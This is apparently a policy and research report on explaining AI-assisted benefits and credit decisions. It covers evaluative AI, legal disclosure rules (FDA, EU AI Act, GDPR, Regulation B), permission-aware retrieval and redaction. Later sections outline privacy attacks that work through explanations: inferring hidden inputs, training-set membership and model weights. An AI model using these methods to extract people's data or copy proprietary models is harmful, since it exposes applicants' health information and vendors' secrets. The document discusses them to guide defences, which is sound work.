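Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, proposes that systems stop recommending an answer and defending it. They would instead show evidence for and against each possibility and leave the choice to the person. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) demonstrates this with a tool for skin images. The user picks a possible diagnosis, and the tool shows which features of the image count for and against it, using a measure called the weight of evidence. In its basic form, this is

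weight of evidence = log [ p(feature | diagnosis) / p(feature | other diagnoses) ]

If a feature appears in 60% of melanomas and 20% of other lesions, the ratio is 3 and the weight is positive, so the feature supports melanoma.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) tested this approach in experiments in *Towards the New XAI*. People using it decided more accurately and relied less on the system than people given a recommendation or only an explanation. However, they were slightly more likely to reject good advice than people given a recommendation.

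The main drawback of this design is the effort it takes. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) notes that people may prefer a simple recommendation, and considers the design best suited to experts who have time to explore the options. Miller accepts that recommendations may still be best for decisions made at scale. Benefits decisions have serious consequences but also come in large numbers, so it is unclear which approach suits them. Statistical evidence is also a poor fit for eligibility rules. Even if most people without a tenancy agreement are ineligible, that does not appear to be a lawful reason to refuse a particular applicant.

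### Marking doubt and contradictions

Reviewers can use marked uncertainty to decide where to spend their time, provided the marks are reliable. Cohen and colleagues found that the model often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer on LSAT questions, while its probabilities were more spread out on visual puzzles. They calculated that accepting the model's answer whenever its top two probabilities were far enough apart, and otherwise keeping the student's, would have given an accuracy of 69.5% instead of 60.5%. This result is a benchmark rather than a trial because the calculation reused the same students' answers.

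Contradictions within an explanation are easier to check because both statements are on the screen. One of Theta's explanations claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. Kim and colleagues found that people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself than when it was consistent or absent. But only three of the 12 wrong explanations contained a contradiction, and the researchers had not put them there deliberately, so those three questions may differ from the other nine in other ways.

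Kim and colleagues suggest that systems could highlight contradictions for the user. This is still a proposal, and reviewers may wrongly assume that a memo with no highlights has been checked.

### What the caseworker would see

The evidence best supports putting a quotation or calculation beside each claim and having the caseworker decide before he sees the advice. Nobody in these studies tested the two together on benefits files. For the invented application, the screens might appear in this order:

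| Step | On the screen | What the caseworker can check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Each condition in the rules, with passages from the file for and against it, but no advice | Whether the applicant meets the condition; he records a provisional answer |
| 2 | The recommendation beside his own answers | Where they differ |
| 3 | The income line from the employer's letter with its heading, the sum "14,000 × 12 = 168,000", and the limit for her household | Whether 14,000 is monthly or annual pay, and whether the limit is the right one |
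| 4 | The documents searched for proof of residence, and the names used in the search | Whether the search missed a tenancy agreement in her maiden name |
| 5 | Warnings about claims with no quotation and cited documents he can't open | Which parts of the memo remain unchecked |

The heading "annual salary" above 14,000 makes it plain that the figure should not have been multiplied by 12. The residence ground has no passage to quote. A record of the search shows only where the system looked, so the caseworker also needs to be able to search the whole file himself. He needs this at step 1 too, in case the system left out a passage that favours the applicant.

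The score of 0.38 can come last, since he can't use it to look anything up. Ordinary software can produce the warnings in step 5, so the language model doesn't have to judge its own memo. The agency should also measure how often caseworkers overrule correct advice, because the meal experiment suggests that this will offset some of the gain.

### Checking a case and auditing a system

This design doesn't require the memo to be faithful. If the caseworker confirms that the required proof of residence is missing, he can refuse the application on that ground even if the psychiatric report lowered the score. Fok and Weld compare this with a person who reaches an answer by intuition and then finds an argument for it. Other people can check the argument even though it doesn't describe how she reached the answer. Conversely, the full list of weights in a large scoring model would be faithful but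 useless for checking one application.

Fok and Weld limit this argument to single decisions, and it fails for an audit of bias. Suppose 200 applicants lack proof of residence, and half of them have a psychiatric report on file. The system advises refusing 90 of the 100 with a report and 50 of the 100 without one. For the other 60, it advises asking for the missing document. All 140 refusal memos correctly cite the missing proof. Caseworkers could check every memo without error and never notice that applicants with psychiatric reports are refused more often.

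An auditor would have to compare the two groups, including applicants the system did not recommend refusing. She would then run the same files again without the psychiatric reports. If the gap between the groups disappeared, the reports were influencing the recommendations, whatever reason appeared in the memos.

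## What must be disclosed by law, and what may be withheld?

The caseworker, the applicant and the auditor have different legal claims to information about the same refusal, so a rule that helps one may not help the others. The main US and EU rules also differ in whether they require disclosure of the actual basis of one decision or only a general description of the system.

| Rule | Who receives the information | What they receive | One decision or the system in general? |
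|---|---|---|---|
| US exemption for clinical software | Health professional | Inputs, method, study results, facts about the patient | Both, but more about the system |
| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Organisation using the system, and its reviewers | Instructions and means of oversight | The system |
| EU AI Act, Articles 12 and 26 | The organisation, and authorities on request | Logs | Events in each run, without reasons |
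| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Person affected | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | One decision |
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Person affected by an automated decision | How the system used their data | One decision |
| US Regulation B | Person refused credit | Principal reasons | One decision |

### Doctors and the US exemption

US law generally treats software that helps diagnose or treat disease as a medical device, regulated by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts decision support software that meets four criteria. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace. It must use the kind of medical information found in patient records and clinical guidelines, and it must support a health professional, not a patient. It must also let that professional independently review the basis of its recommendations,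 so that she does not rely primarily on them.

A developer must therefore disclose the basis for its software's output to qualify for the exemption. A developer that keeps the basis hidden can still sell it, but the software will be regulated as a device. Software that analyzes X-rays is a device however well its output is explained, so the heat-map tools in the experiments with doctors could not have qualified for the exemption.

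FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January, explains how the regulator interprets the last criterion. It recommends that developers provide:

- the software's purpose, intended users and intended patients
- the inputs, how to obtain them and what quality they need
- a plain-language account of the method, the data behind it and the results of clinical studies
- relevant facts about the individual patient, including any missing, corrupted or unexpected data

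The guidance isn't binding, and a developer may satisfy the law in another way. But the FDA expects adequate background information even when the software is complex or proprietary. It also wants developers to put the most important information first and avoid overloading the doctor.

One acceptable example is software that lists treatments for end-stage kidney disease. It names the practice guidelines it follows, shows how the patient's record matches their criteria, and indicates whether any expected information was missing. A doctor can check this much as the caseworker checks the residence rule.

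Another example, a system that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, was trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. It still fails because the doctor can't tell what information it took from the patient's record, whether the developer tested it on independent data, or which key variables influenced the suggestions. Of these, the key variables come closest to the actual basis for the suggestions. A description of the training data would not tell the doctor why this patient got this list.

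The FDA does not consider software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to meet the criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis. A sepsis alarm is therefore a device. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against a tool that estimates a patient's future cardiovascular risk from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but it would regulate the same tool if the tool predicted a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours.

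The FDA's reasoning rests partly on automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions. A doctor may follow wrong advice, or fail to act because the software did not prompt her, and the FDA argues that urgency makes both errors more likely. That seems right, but participants in the overreliance experiments accepted many wrong answers even when there was no emergency.

The exemption also depends on what the software is intended to enable. A developer doesn't have to show that doctors catch more errors with the information than without it. The FDA notes only that some developers may need usability testing to check whether their design meets the criterion.

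### Instructions, oversight and logs in the EU

Most duties in the EU's AI Act concern "high-risk" systems, including those that assess creditworthiness or eligibility for public benefits. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops the system, from the deployer, which uses it. If the benefits agency bought its system, the vendor is the provider and the agency is the deployer.

Article 13 requires the provider to make the system transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output. The provider must supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and oversight measures. The instructions must also describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable". The agency therefore receives a manual for the system, but Article 13 does not clearly require an explanation of each recommendation.

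Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and remain aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, the agency must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and tell applicants that it uses such a system. Awareness of automation bias is probably the weakest of these protections, because many participants in the overreliance experiments knew that the system was fallible.

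Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the system operates. It lists the minimum that logs must contain for remote biometric identification systems, but not for systems used in benefits or credit. A log from one of those systems might therefore comply even if it recorded that a search ran but left out the documents the search found, as OpenTelemetry does by default.

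The agency must keep the logs under its control for at least six months. Unless another law requires longer storage, the log may no longer exist by the end of an applicant's eight-month appeal. The AI Act gives the applicant no right to read the log, although data protection law may entitle her to the personal data in it.

Authorities have better access. A provider must hand over logs under its control if a competent authority makes a reasoned request. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, also strengthened the position of public bodies that enforce fundamental rights, such as anti-discrimination bodies. They can obtain documentation through the market surveillance authority, which must request it from the provider or deployer if necessary.

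The Omnibus postponed the duties in Articles 12, 13, 14 and 26. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* describes the core obligations as otherwise unchanged.

| System | When these duties apply |
|---|---|
| New system for benefits or credit | From 2 December 2027 |
| New high-risk AI in a medical device | From 2 August 2028 |
| Private system already in use on the relevant date | Only after a significant change to its design |
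| Public authority's system already in use on that date | By 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The law firm Reed Smith confirms that medical devices remain covered, with the 2028 date. Under this wording, a private lender that starts using a system in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design could avoid these duties indefinitely. That may be hard with a language model, because vendors often replace their models. Whether a new model counts as a significant design change could become an important dispute.

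### What an EU applicant can demand

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The right has exceptions, for instance where a law authorises the decision. Even when an exception applies, the decision may not rely on health data, such as the psychiatric report, unless the person has explicitly consented or the law allows it for reasons of substantial public interest, with suitable safeguards. When a decision falls under Article 22, Article 15(1)(h) entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

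Article 22 doesn't seem to apply if a caseworker genuinely reviews each recommendation. But in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it. The benefits agency differs in that it produces its own scores, but similar reasoning could apply if its caseworkers nearly always follow them. The applicant may then have a right to an explanation only as long as caseworkers rely too heavily on the scores.

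*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case at the Court of Justice of the European Union, concerned a €10-a-month mobile phone contract. The operator refused the customer, known as CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy enough. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". When Austria's data protection authority ordered it to explain the assessment, it replied that it had already told her enough and that the rest was a trade secret.

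An Austrian court found in 2019 that the company had broken the law, but the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had already met its obligation. CK sued again, and the Vienna court that heard the case noticed clear signs that the company's explanation was false. The score it had sent CK showed very good credit standing, but the refusal was based on an assessment that she could not afford €10 a month.

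That court appointed an expert, who said CK would need her own data, the value assigned to each factor, the ranges within which different data received the same value, and the formula. The expert said the company should also give her a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

The Court of Justice held that CK had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. The explanation had to let her understand which of her data the system had used. The company could not meet this requirement by sending her a complex formula or a description of every step, because neither would be concise and intelligible. It also could not refuse to explain because the system was complex. If the two assessments did differ, the company also had to explain how it had obtained the one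 that led to the refusal.

The Court suggested that, for a credit profile, it might be enough to explain how far different personal data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, such as telling the benefits applicant that proof of residence would have raised her score above the threshold. That explanation would be inadequate if her income were also enough to justify refusal, because she would still be refused with the proof. The judgment does not address this problem, but it ties the right to an explanation to a person's ability to contest the decision, which is a good argument for giving both grounds.

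Article 86 of the AI Act could help applicants whose cases a person has reviewed. It gives people affected by a high-risk system a right to clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, an unofficial guide, notes that the deployer must provide these explanations even when a person makes the final decision.

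It is uncertain how much of the actual basis this right covers. The agency might describe the system's role as advisory and give residence and income as the main elements of the decision. The applicant would then know the caseworker's official reasons, but not that a psychiatric report had lowered the score. Courts could read "role" more broadly and require the agency to disclose the report's influence, which would make the right far more useful.

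It is also unclear when Article 86 starts to apply. It seems to have applied since 2 August 2026, because it is outside the part of the Act that the Omnibus postponed, but the rules that classify systems as high-risk are inside that part. The amended Article 111 also exempts high-risk systems already in use before the postponed date, unless their design later changes significantly, and gives public authorities until August 2030 to comply. An applicant refused in October 2026 may therefore be unable to rely on Article 86.

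### Reasons for refusing credit in the US

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a US lender that refuses someone credit to give the specific principal reasons, either in its notice or on request. Writing that the applicant failed to reach the minimum score isn't enough. According to the official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender considered or scored. The lender may not leave out a principal reason just because the applicant wouldn't understand how it relates to creditworthiness.

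This is the clearest requirement in any of these rules to disclose the actual basis for a decision, but it does not require a full explanation. A lender can write "length of residence" without explaining how or why this counted against the applicant.

The commentary also leaves some choice in selecting reason codes. A lender may look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below people who just passed, or below all applicants. Suppose its scoring system gives these points:

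| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 30 | 24 |
| Time at address | 5 | 10 | 12 |

Compared with people who barely passed, she is 10 points short on income and 5 on time at her address, so income comes first. Compared with all applicants, she is 4 points short on income and 7 on time at her address, so the order reverses. With only two factors, the lender could list both. But a model may have twenty, and according to the commentary, listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help. The choice of comparison can then determine which reasons the applicant learns.

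If a loan application fails the scoring stage, the reasons given for refusal must come from the factors scored. If it passes and a loan officer then refuses it, the reasons must come from the factors she reviewed. This works well when the two stages are separate, but less well with a support system, because the officer sees the system's advice before deciding and both may have contributed to the decision. If she accepted the advice without examining the file, giving only the reasons she might have found there would be misleading.

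Two Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) circulars used to warn lenders about such problems. Circular 2022-03 told them not to use algorithms so complex that they could not give specific and accurate reasons for their decisions. Lenders that relied on explanations calculated after the decision also had to be able to validate the accuracy of those explanations. Circular 2023-03 warned against choosing a phrase from the CFPB's sample form if it did not reflect the real reason.

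The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with 65 other guidance documents (Federal Register, 2025). It called the withdrawal "not necessarily final", but said it would not enforce or rely on the guidance during its review. The statute, Regulation B and the official commentary remain in place, so lenders still owe applicants accurate reasons. They no longer have the regulator's explanation of how this duty applies to complex models. They also face less risk of federal enforcement, because the CFPB said it would limit its enforcement to what the law requires.

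CFPB's *Regulations and policy* lists two later changes to Regulation B, neither of which concerns the duty to give reasons. They matter more to auditors. The first removed the "effects test", under which a lender could break the law through a neutral-looking practice that harmed one group more than others. It took effect on 21 July 2026, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. An auditor who finds that a score leads to one racial group being refused more often can no longer rely on the effects test to show a breach of Regulation B. The second change, issued in May 2026, removed the reasons for denial from the data that lenders must report on small business loans, so regulators will not receive stated reasons they could compare across lenders.

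### Trade secrets and other people's data

Austrian law generally denied people access to information if disclosure would compromise a company's trade secret. The Court of Justice rejected this general exclusion in CK's case. A company that claims secrecy must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in the particular case and decides how much the person may see. A judge may therefore read the formula while CK receives only a summary, but secrecy does not justify refusing her all information.

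The same procedure applies to other people's personal data. The list of scores that the expert wanted would help show whether the company had described its method truthfully, but it would also contain other customers' data. The judge could inspect the full list and give CK only part of it. In the benefits case, the employer's letter might mention a colleague's pay, which the agency could black out before sending her a copy.

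A benefits agency that buys an AI system may not have the formula behind it, because the vendor may withhold it for commercial reasons. The agency must still give the applicant an explanation if the decision falls under Article 22, so its contract with the vendor should guarantee access to the information it needs to do so.

### Showing no more than necessary

Disclosure to the reviewer also has limits. The data minimisation principle in Article 5 of the GDPR requires personal data to be adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary for the purpose of the processing. This may justify withholding the psychiatric report from a caseworker who checks only residence and income.

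But the principle applies to the software too. If the report is irrelevant to both conditions, the system should not have used it in the score. If it is relevant, the agency needs to include a reviewer who is permitted to read it. The agency would find it hardest to justify giving the model a report that no reviewer may see.

Copying every retrieved passage into a log creates a second store of health data, but if the log records too little, an auditor can't tell what the model received. The agency could record each document's identifier, version and page numbers, and leave the text in the original file. An auditor could then reconstruct the model's input if the agency had kept that version of the file.

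An auditor who wants to compare applicants with and without psychiatric reports has to process health data. The Omnibus allows providers and deployers to do this exceptionally, when it is strictly necessary to detect and correct certain harmful biases. They must follow strict safeguards, and the GDPR still applies. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the new provision does not oblige deployers to look for bias.

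In the US, the health privacy rules under HIPAA generally require hospitals, insurers and their contractors to make reasonable efforts to limit the patient information they use or disclose to the minimum necessary. This limit does not apply when a health care provider requests or receives the information for treatment. A specialist who reviews an AI system's treatment advice can therefore receive the full record from another hospital. Each hospital must also set policies on which of its staff need which information, and these may give treating doctors and nurses access to the whole record.

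An employee who checks a billing code that the system suggested has a narrower purpose than the treating doctor and should see less. Psychotherapy notes that are kept separately have stronger protection, and sharing them usually requires the patient's authorisation. Outside such cases, the minimum-necessary rule is a poor reason to withhold the evidence for a recommendation from the treating doctor.

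### Does any rule require a test of faithfulness?

None of these rules requires an organisation to test whether its explanations are faithful, for example by removing an input and running the system again. The FDA asks for clinical results, which can show whether recommendations are accurate, and sometimes for usability tests, which can show whether doctors understand the information. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate, but this requirement concerns their output. A system could meet both standards and still give false reasons for correct recommendations.

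Regulation B and the GDPR require part of what a faithfulness test would check. A lender must give the factors it actually scored, and Dun & Bradstreet must explain the procedure it actually applied. An organisation that gives false reasons can therefore break the law even though it had no duty to test them. The withdrawn CFPB circular came closest to requiring tests, because it expected lenders to be able to validate explanations calculated after the decision.

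The expert in CK's case proposed, in effect, a prediction test. It would apply the company's disclosed rule to other customers' data and compare the results with their actual scores. If the rule reproduced only 120 of 200 scores, it would be false or incomplete. The Court of Justice did not give CK a right to run this check herself, but a judge or data protection authority could order the company to provide the data for it.

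They will do so only if somebody suspects a problem. CK had an unusually good clue, because a very good credit score is a strange explanation for a refusal. If the company had sent her a false explanation that fitted the refusal, she would have had much less reason to go to court.

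## What happens when the reviewer may not see the evidence?

The caseworker in the benefits case can open the residence rule and the employer's letter but not the psychiatric report. Privacy law may justify that restriction, but he then has to review advice that may rest on a document he can't check. How much this matters depends on where the agency's software applies its access rules.

### How permissions enter a search

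In a system that retrieves documents, access control can affect every step:

1. The software runs the search under an identity. This may be the caseworker's own account or a service account, which belongs to the system and often has wider access.
2. The software removes documents that this identity may not read, either before or after it ranks the results.
3. The remaining passages go to the language model. Some systems first strip out names, diagnoses or other sensitive details.
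4. The model writes the memo and its citations. When the caseworker clicks on a citation, the document store checks his permissions, whichever identity the search used.
5. The software writes the log. Sure (2026), in *AGL-1*, a proposed model for governing AI systems in large organisations, wants it to include at least the query, the identity, the permission decision and the reason for it, and the identifiers and versions of the sources.

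Suppose the model receives the five best passages, and two of them are restricted. Filtering before ranking replaces those two with the next best permitted passages, while filtering afterwards leaves the model with only three. Filtering the finished memo is much weaker protection because, as *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out, permission rules can hardly constrain what a model writes once it has read a document.

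Some filters check the user's account against a list of permitted readers. Others try to infer from the wording of a question or passage whether it is sensitive. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a review, reports that the recall of one company's confidentiality filter fell to 74.35% when users left project names out of their questions, so it missed about a quarter of what it should have caught. A filter that recognises medical material by words such as "diagnosis" could similarly miss a social worker's note about a hospital stay. Checking a list is more dependable, but the documents must be labelled correctly. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes that access and privacy controls commonly reduce usefulness, speed or search quality.

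### Whose permissions should the search use?

Suppose the applicant's approval score is 0.38 when the system has the psychiatric report and 0.70 when it doesn't. The threshold is 0.50, and a supervisor has clearance to read the report.

| Account used for the search | Score | Advice | Can the caseworker open every source? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworker's | 0.70 | Approve | Yes |
| Supervisor's | 0.38 | Refuse | No |
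| System's | 0.38 | Refuse | No |

If the search uses the account of whoever opens the file, the caseworker can check every citation, but the advice depends on who asks. The system recommends approval if the caseworker opens the applicant's file and refusal if the supervisor does. An auditor who reruns the file under her own account may get a different result from both, which is a good reason to log whose account was used. The caseworker also has no sign that the system lacked a document. This could hurt the applicant in another case, where the report might record a three-month hospital stay that explains why she has no proof of residence.

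If the search always uses the system's user account, everyone gets the same advice, but the caseworker can't check part of the evidence behind it. If the memo quotes the locked report, he learns what is in it despite the lock.

The agency could instead base permissions on the task. Sure argues that a system should consider the workflow and the purpose of a search as well as the user. Everyone who checks residence and income, including the supervisor, would then search the same set of documents. The advice would no longer depend on who asked, and they could all open every document it cited. The agency would have to choose the set carefully, since a document outside it can't help the applicant.

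### Redacting the memo

An agency that keeps the system's wide access might delete the citation of the psychiatric report and any sentence that draws on it. The memo would then give only residence and income as grounds, with two citations that the caseworker can open. He would probably find it clearer than the original, but the unexplained citation was his only sign that something else had influenced the advice. The memo would omit what lowered the score from 0.70 to 0.38, even though each remaining sentence may be true.

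Whether such a memo is faithful depends on when the software removed the information. If it removed the report before the system processed the file, the report could not have affected the advice, so the memo omits nothing by not mentioning it. If it removed references to the report afterwards, the memo is misleading. The wording could be identical in both cases, so the log has to record when the software removed the information.

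Marking a redaction is more honest than hiding it, but the label can reveal the protected information. A caseworker who reads "psychiatric report withheld" learns that the applicant has seen a psychiatrist. The label "one source withheld" reveals less, unless the agency withholds only medical reports.

Reasoning traces need the same care because they may quote the report. *Lineage-Aware Memory Governance* (Sangaraju and Vissa, 2026) cites a benchmark in which messages between AI agents leaked sensitive data at a rate of 68.8%, compared with 27.2% for final outputs. The benchmark measured messages rather than traces, but both are intermediate text that people often don't check. Hiding the trace protects the applicant's privacy, but it also removes text that, in Young's comparison, was more likely than the final answer to mention an influence.

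### Who may read a summary of several files?

Support systems may save summaries and calculations for later use. A saved summary can contain restricted information without being marked as restricted. *MAP-Graph* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with an intersection rule, which lets only readers with access to every source read the summary. The readers in the paper are software agents, but the rule works the same way for staff.

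| | Income file | Residence file | Psychiatric report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworker | Yes | Yes | No |
| Supervisor | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Medical adviser | No | Yes | Yes |
| Payments clerk | Yes | No | No |

The caseworker and the supervisor may read a summary of the income and residence files. Only the supervisor may read a summary that also covers the psychiatric report. If the supervisor had no access to that report either, nobody would qualify to read the second summary. MAP-Graph then gives access to the agent that wrote it, so the benefits agency's software could go on using a summary that no member of staff could check.

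The rule also has to account for later changes in access. MAP-Graph sets the list of readers when it saves a summary. When someone requests that summary, MAP-Graph checks the list and any source the summary refers to directly, but not every earlier record. If the agency narrows access to the psychiatric report, a summary based on another summary of the report might keep its old list of readers.

Wang and colleagues tested the system on 2,700 invented tasks in office work, software engineering and research. It blocked every unauthorised read that they observed. Two simpler systems, which checked only a record's own access labels, let 43.08% of such reads through. When the researchers removed the permission filter from their system, the share of exactly correct decisions rose from 72.70% to 78.63%, but every observed unauthorised read succeeded. A later check still stopped most forbidden actions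 but could not undo the reading. An agency that measured only the quality of its decisions would have preferred the version without the filter. The test used one run with a small model, so the size of the gain may not carry over to real files.

Calculated results raise the same problem as summaries. Sangaraju and Vissa describe a finance department that uses customers' incomes to pick out 12,400 high-value customers, then saves the list without the incomes. The marketing department isn't allowed to use income data, but it receives this list when it asks for "high-value customers".

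Their remedy is to record which columns each result draws on and to release the result only to people who may see every sensitive column used. In their experiments, shared memory without this check leaked results between departments at rates of 18.8% to 25.5%. With complete records, the design guarantees zero leakage, as they acknowledge. The more informative result is that measured leakage stopped only when 75% to 90% of the derivation records were present. The check also misses sensitive information stored under another name. For example, a column called "support needs" could pass even if somebody had filled it in from psychiatric reports.

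Applied strictly, the intersection rule also covers the recommendation. The score of 0.38 was calculated partly from the psychiatric report, so the caseworker shouldn't see the score or the advice to refuse that follows from it.

### Working out a hidden value from a chart

A chart of feature attributions can disclose a restricted value even if the agency hides its bar. Take a scoring model that simply adds up weighted inputs, one of which is a severity rating from 0 to 10 in the psychiatric report. The average rating is 2, and each further point lowers the score by 0.04. The baseline score is 0.60, the applicant's score is 0.38, and the visible bars add up to −0.06. Since Shapley values must account for the whole difference from the baseline,

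hidden contribution = (0.38 − 0.60) − (−0.06) = −0.16

severity rating = 2 + (−0.16 / −0.04) = 6

The caseworker would need to know the average and the weight, but he might work them out from other files where he is allowed to see the rating.

Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, review 25 attacks that use explanations. One recovers the inputs of a linear model without error from exact Shapley values. Another works on more complex models and succeeded against services from Google, Microsoft and IBM. The attacker submits cases of his own, learns how their inputs relate to the explanations, then reconstructs another person's inputs from her explanation. He needs a copy of that explanation, perhaps from a forwarded email or a stolen file. Neural networks were generally the most vulnerable, and the attacker recovered the inputs most important to the model more reliably than the rest.

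Leaving the sensitive input out of the model doesn't fully solve this. In another of the attacks, researchers inferred attributes such as race or sex from explanations even when the model had never used those attributes, because other inputs were correlated with them. Similarly, the contributions of employment gaps and changes of address might reveal something about the psychiatric report.

### Who was in the training data?

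Explanations can also reveal whose records the developer used to train the model. If an agency trained a model only on fraud cases, for example, learning that someone's record was among them would reveal that the person had been accused of fraud. Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, tested whether an attacker who already has a person's record can tell from the model's explanation for that record whether it was in the training data.

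Their main attack uses the gradients for a record's inputs. Training tends to push the boundary between possible answers away from the training records. A small change to such a record therefore affects the output less, and its gradients are closer to zero. The attacker measures their spread,

spread = Σ (gradient of each input − average gradient)²

and guesses that the record was in the training data if the spread is below a threshold. Gradients of 0.1, 0 and −0.1 have a spread of 0.02, while gradients of 1, 0 and −1 have a spread of 2. With a threshold of 0.5, the attacker would guess that only the first record was in the training data.

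Half of the records in each test came from the training data, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The attack beat guessing on shopping histories with 600 inputs and on Texas hospital stays with 6,170. It failed on census data and on records of diabetic patients, which had far fewer inputs. The models also differed in how closely they fitted their training data. The Texas model was right on 98% of its training records and 52% of new ones, while the census model scored 85% on both. A benefits model with a few dozen inputs is probably more like the census model, if its developers have avoided overfitting.

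Shokri and colleagues found no leak through LIME, but their experiments were small, and on the shopping data the gradient attack also failed at that size. They also found that attacks using both the explanations and the model's predictions worked no better than attacks using only the stronger of the two. Hiding the explanation may therefore achieve little if the system still shows detailed probabilities.

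Explanations that show past cases, such as the training records that most influenced the system's advice, are much riskier. Shokri and colleagues gave simple models records from the models' training data and checked whether each record appeared in the explanation of its own prediction.

| Training records that appeared in their own explanation | Top record shown | Top 5 shown | Top 10 shown |
|---|---|---|---|
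| Census | 10% | 21% | 28% |
| Diabetic patients | 33% | 63% | 75% |
| Diabetic patients aged 0–10 | 61% | 100% | 100% |

Unusual people's records tend to influence a model more, which puts small groups at greater risk. The figure for young children is based on only about four records in each training set, but the explanation for it is sound. A benefits agency should therefore be wary of showing caseworkers "similar past applicants", especially for rare conditions.

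### Copying the model

A vendor may want to keep its model secret because competitors could copy it or applicants could learn to game it. Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, show that gradients can give the model away. For a linear model,

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

the gradient for the first input is w₁, the gradient for the second is w₂, and so on. One explanation thus reveals every weight.

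A small neural network takes more work to copy. In the networks that Milli and colleagues analyse, the possible inputs fall into regions, and within each region the formula is linear and the gradient stays the same. The attacker picks two points with different gradients and keeps halving the distance between them until he finds a border between regions. The change in the gradient there reveals the weights of one hidden unit, apart from their sign, which he works out with further queries. For a network with h hidden units and d inputs, the attack takes on the order of h log h queries, compared with about d × h if the service returns only its answers. With 50 hidden units and 1,000 inputs, that is a few hundred queries instead of 50,000, ignoring constant factors.

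According to Oksuz and colleagues, the same researchers copied an image classifier to 95% accuracy with 10 queries that returned gradients, compared with 1,000 queries that returned only answers. The reduction was smaller for larger networks. Counterfactual explanations also make a model easier to copy because they show where its decision changes. In another study, a copy of a census income model agreed with the original about 93% of the time after 1,000 queries.

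A refused applicant who receives two reason codes can't use them to copy the system. A public benefits calculator that explains its score for any invented applicant would be much easier to copy. Limiting the number of queries slows copying, but an attacker can spread them over several accounts. A public agency may also decide that its eligibility formula shouldn't be secret, in which case copying does the agency no harm.

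Other protections tend to cover only one kind of leak. *DeepLeak* (2026) tested clipping, masking and adding noise to explanations. The *SoK* review reports that these measures reduced leaks about training data by 46.5% to 95%, while the explanations lost at most 3.3% of their usefulness on average. But training methods that hide who was in the data don't protect a new applicant whose file the explanation describes. To protect her, the agency needs to restrict access to stored explanations and delete them when it no longer needs them. Oksuz and colleagues list this as a proposal, not a tested defence.

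### Handling the psychiatric report

The agency has four main options when the caseworker isn't allowed to read a document. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (Raghav, Pandi and colleagues, 2026) describes software that would support two of them. The software's permission check returns a decision and any duties attached to it, such as notifying someone or obtaining a person's approval. The paper comes from a vendor and describes a design, not an experiment with reviewers.

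| Option | Main drawback | Evidence in the work above |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the caseworker that the system used a withheld source | May reveal that a sensitive record exists | Design only |
| Send the case to a second reviewer with clearance | Takes staff time | Design only |
| Give the caseworker a limited summary | May leak too much or omit what mattered | Tests of automatic filters, not of reviewers' decisions |
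| Exclude evidence he can't read | May lose something that helps the applicant | Tests of permission filtering on invented tasks |

A notice is easy to add, and it at least stops the caseworker from mistaking the memo for a full account. It would help more if it named the affected part, for instance "The score used a source you can't open; the residence and income grounds did not." He still couldn't check the score, so he also needs somewhere to send the case.

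A limited summary works when the reviewer needs only one fact. The medical adviser could write that the applicant was in hospital from March to May and leave out the diagnosis. The intersection rule would keep even this sentence from the reviewer, so the agency must give somebody the authority to release it. It would be risky to leave that decision to a filter that judges sensitivity from wording.

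Excluding the report is the best default for residence and income, because the caseworker can then check everything behind the advice. For other decisions, the agency probably shouldn't let the software decide when a reviewer with clearance is needed. In tests of risky actions, MAP-Graph's final check, which can ask a person to step in, wrongly allowed 41 of 450.

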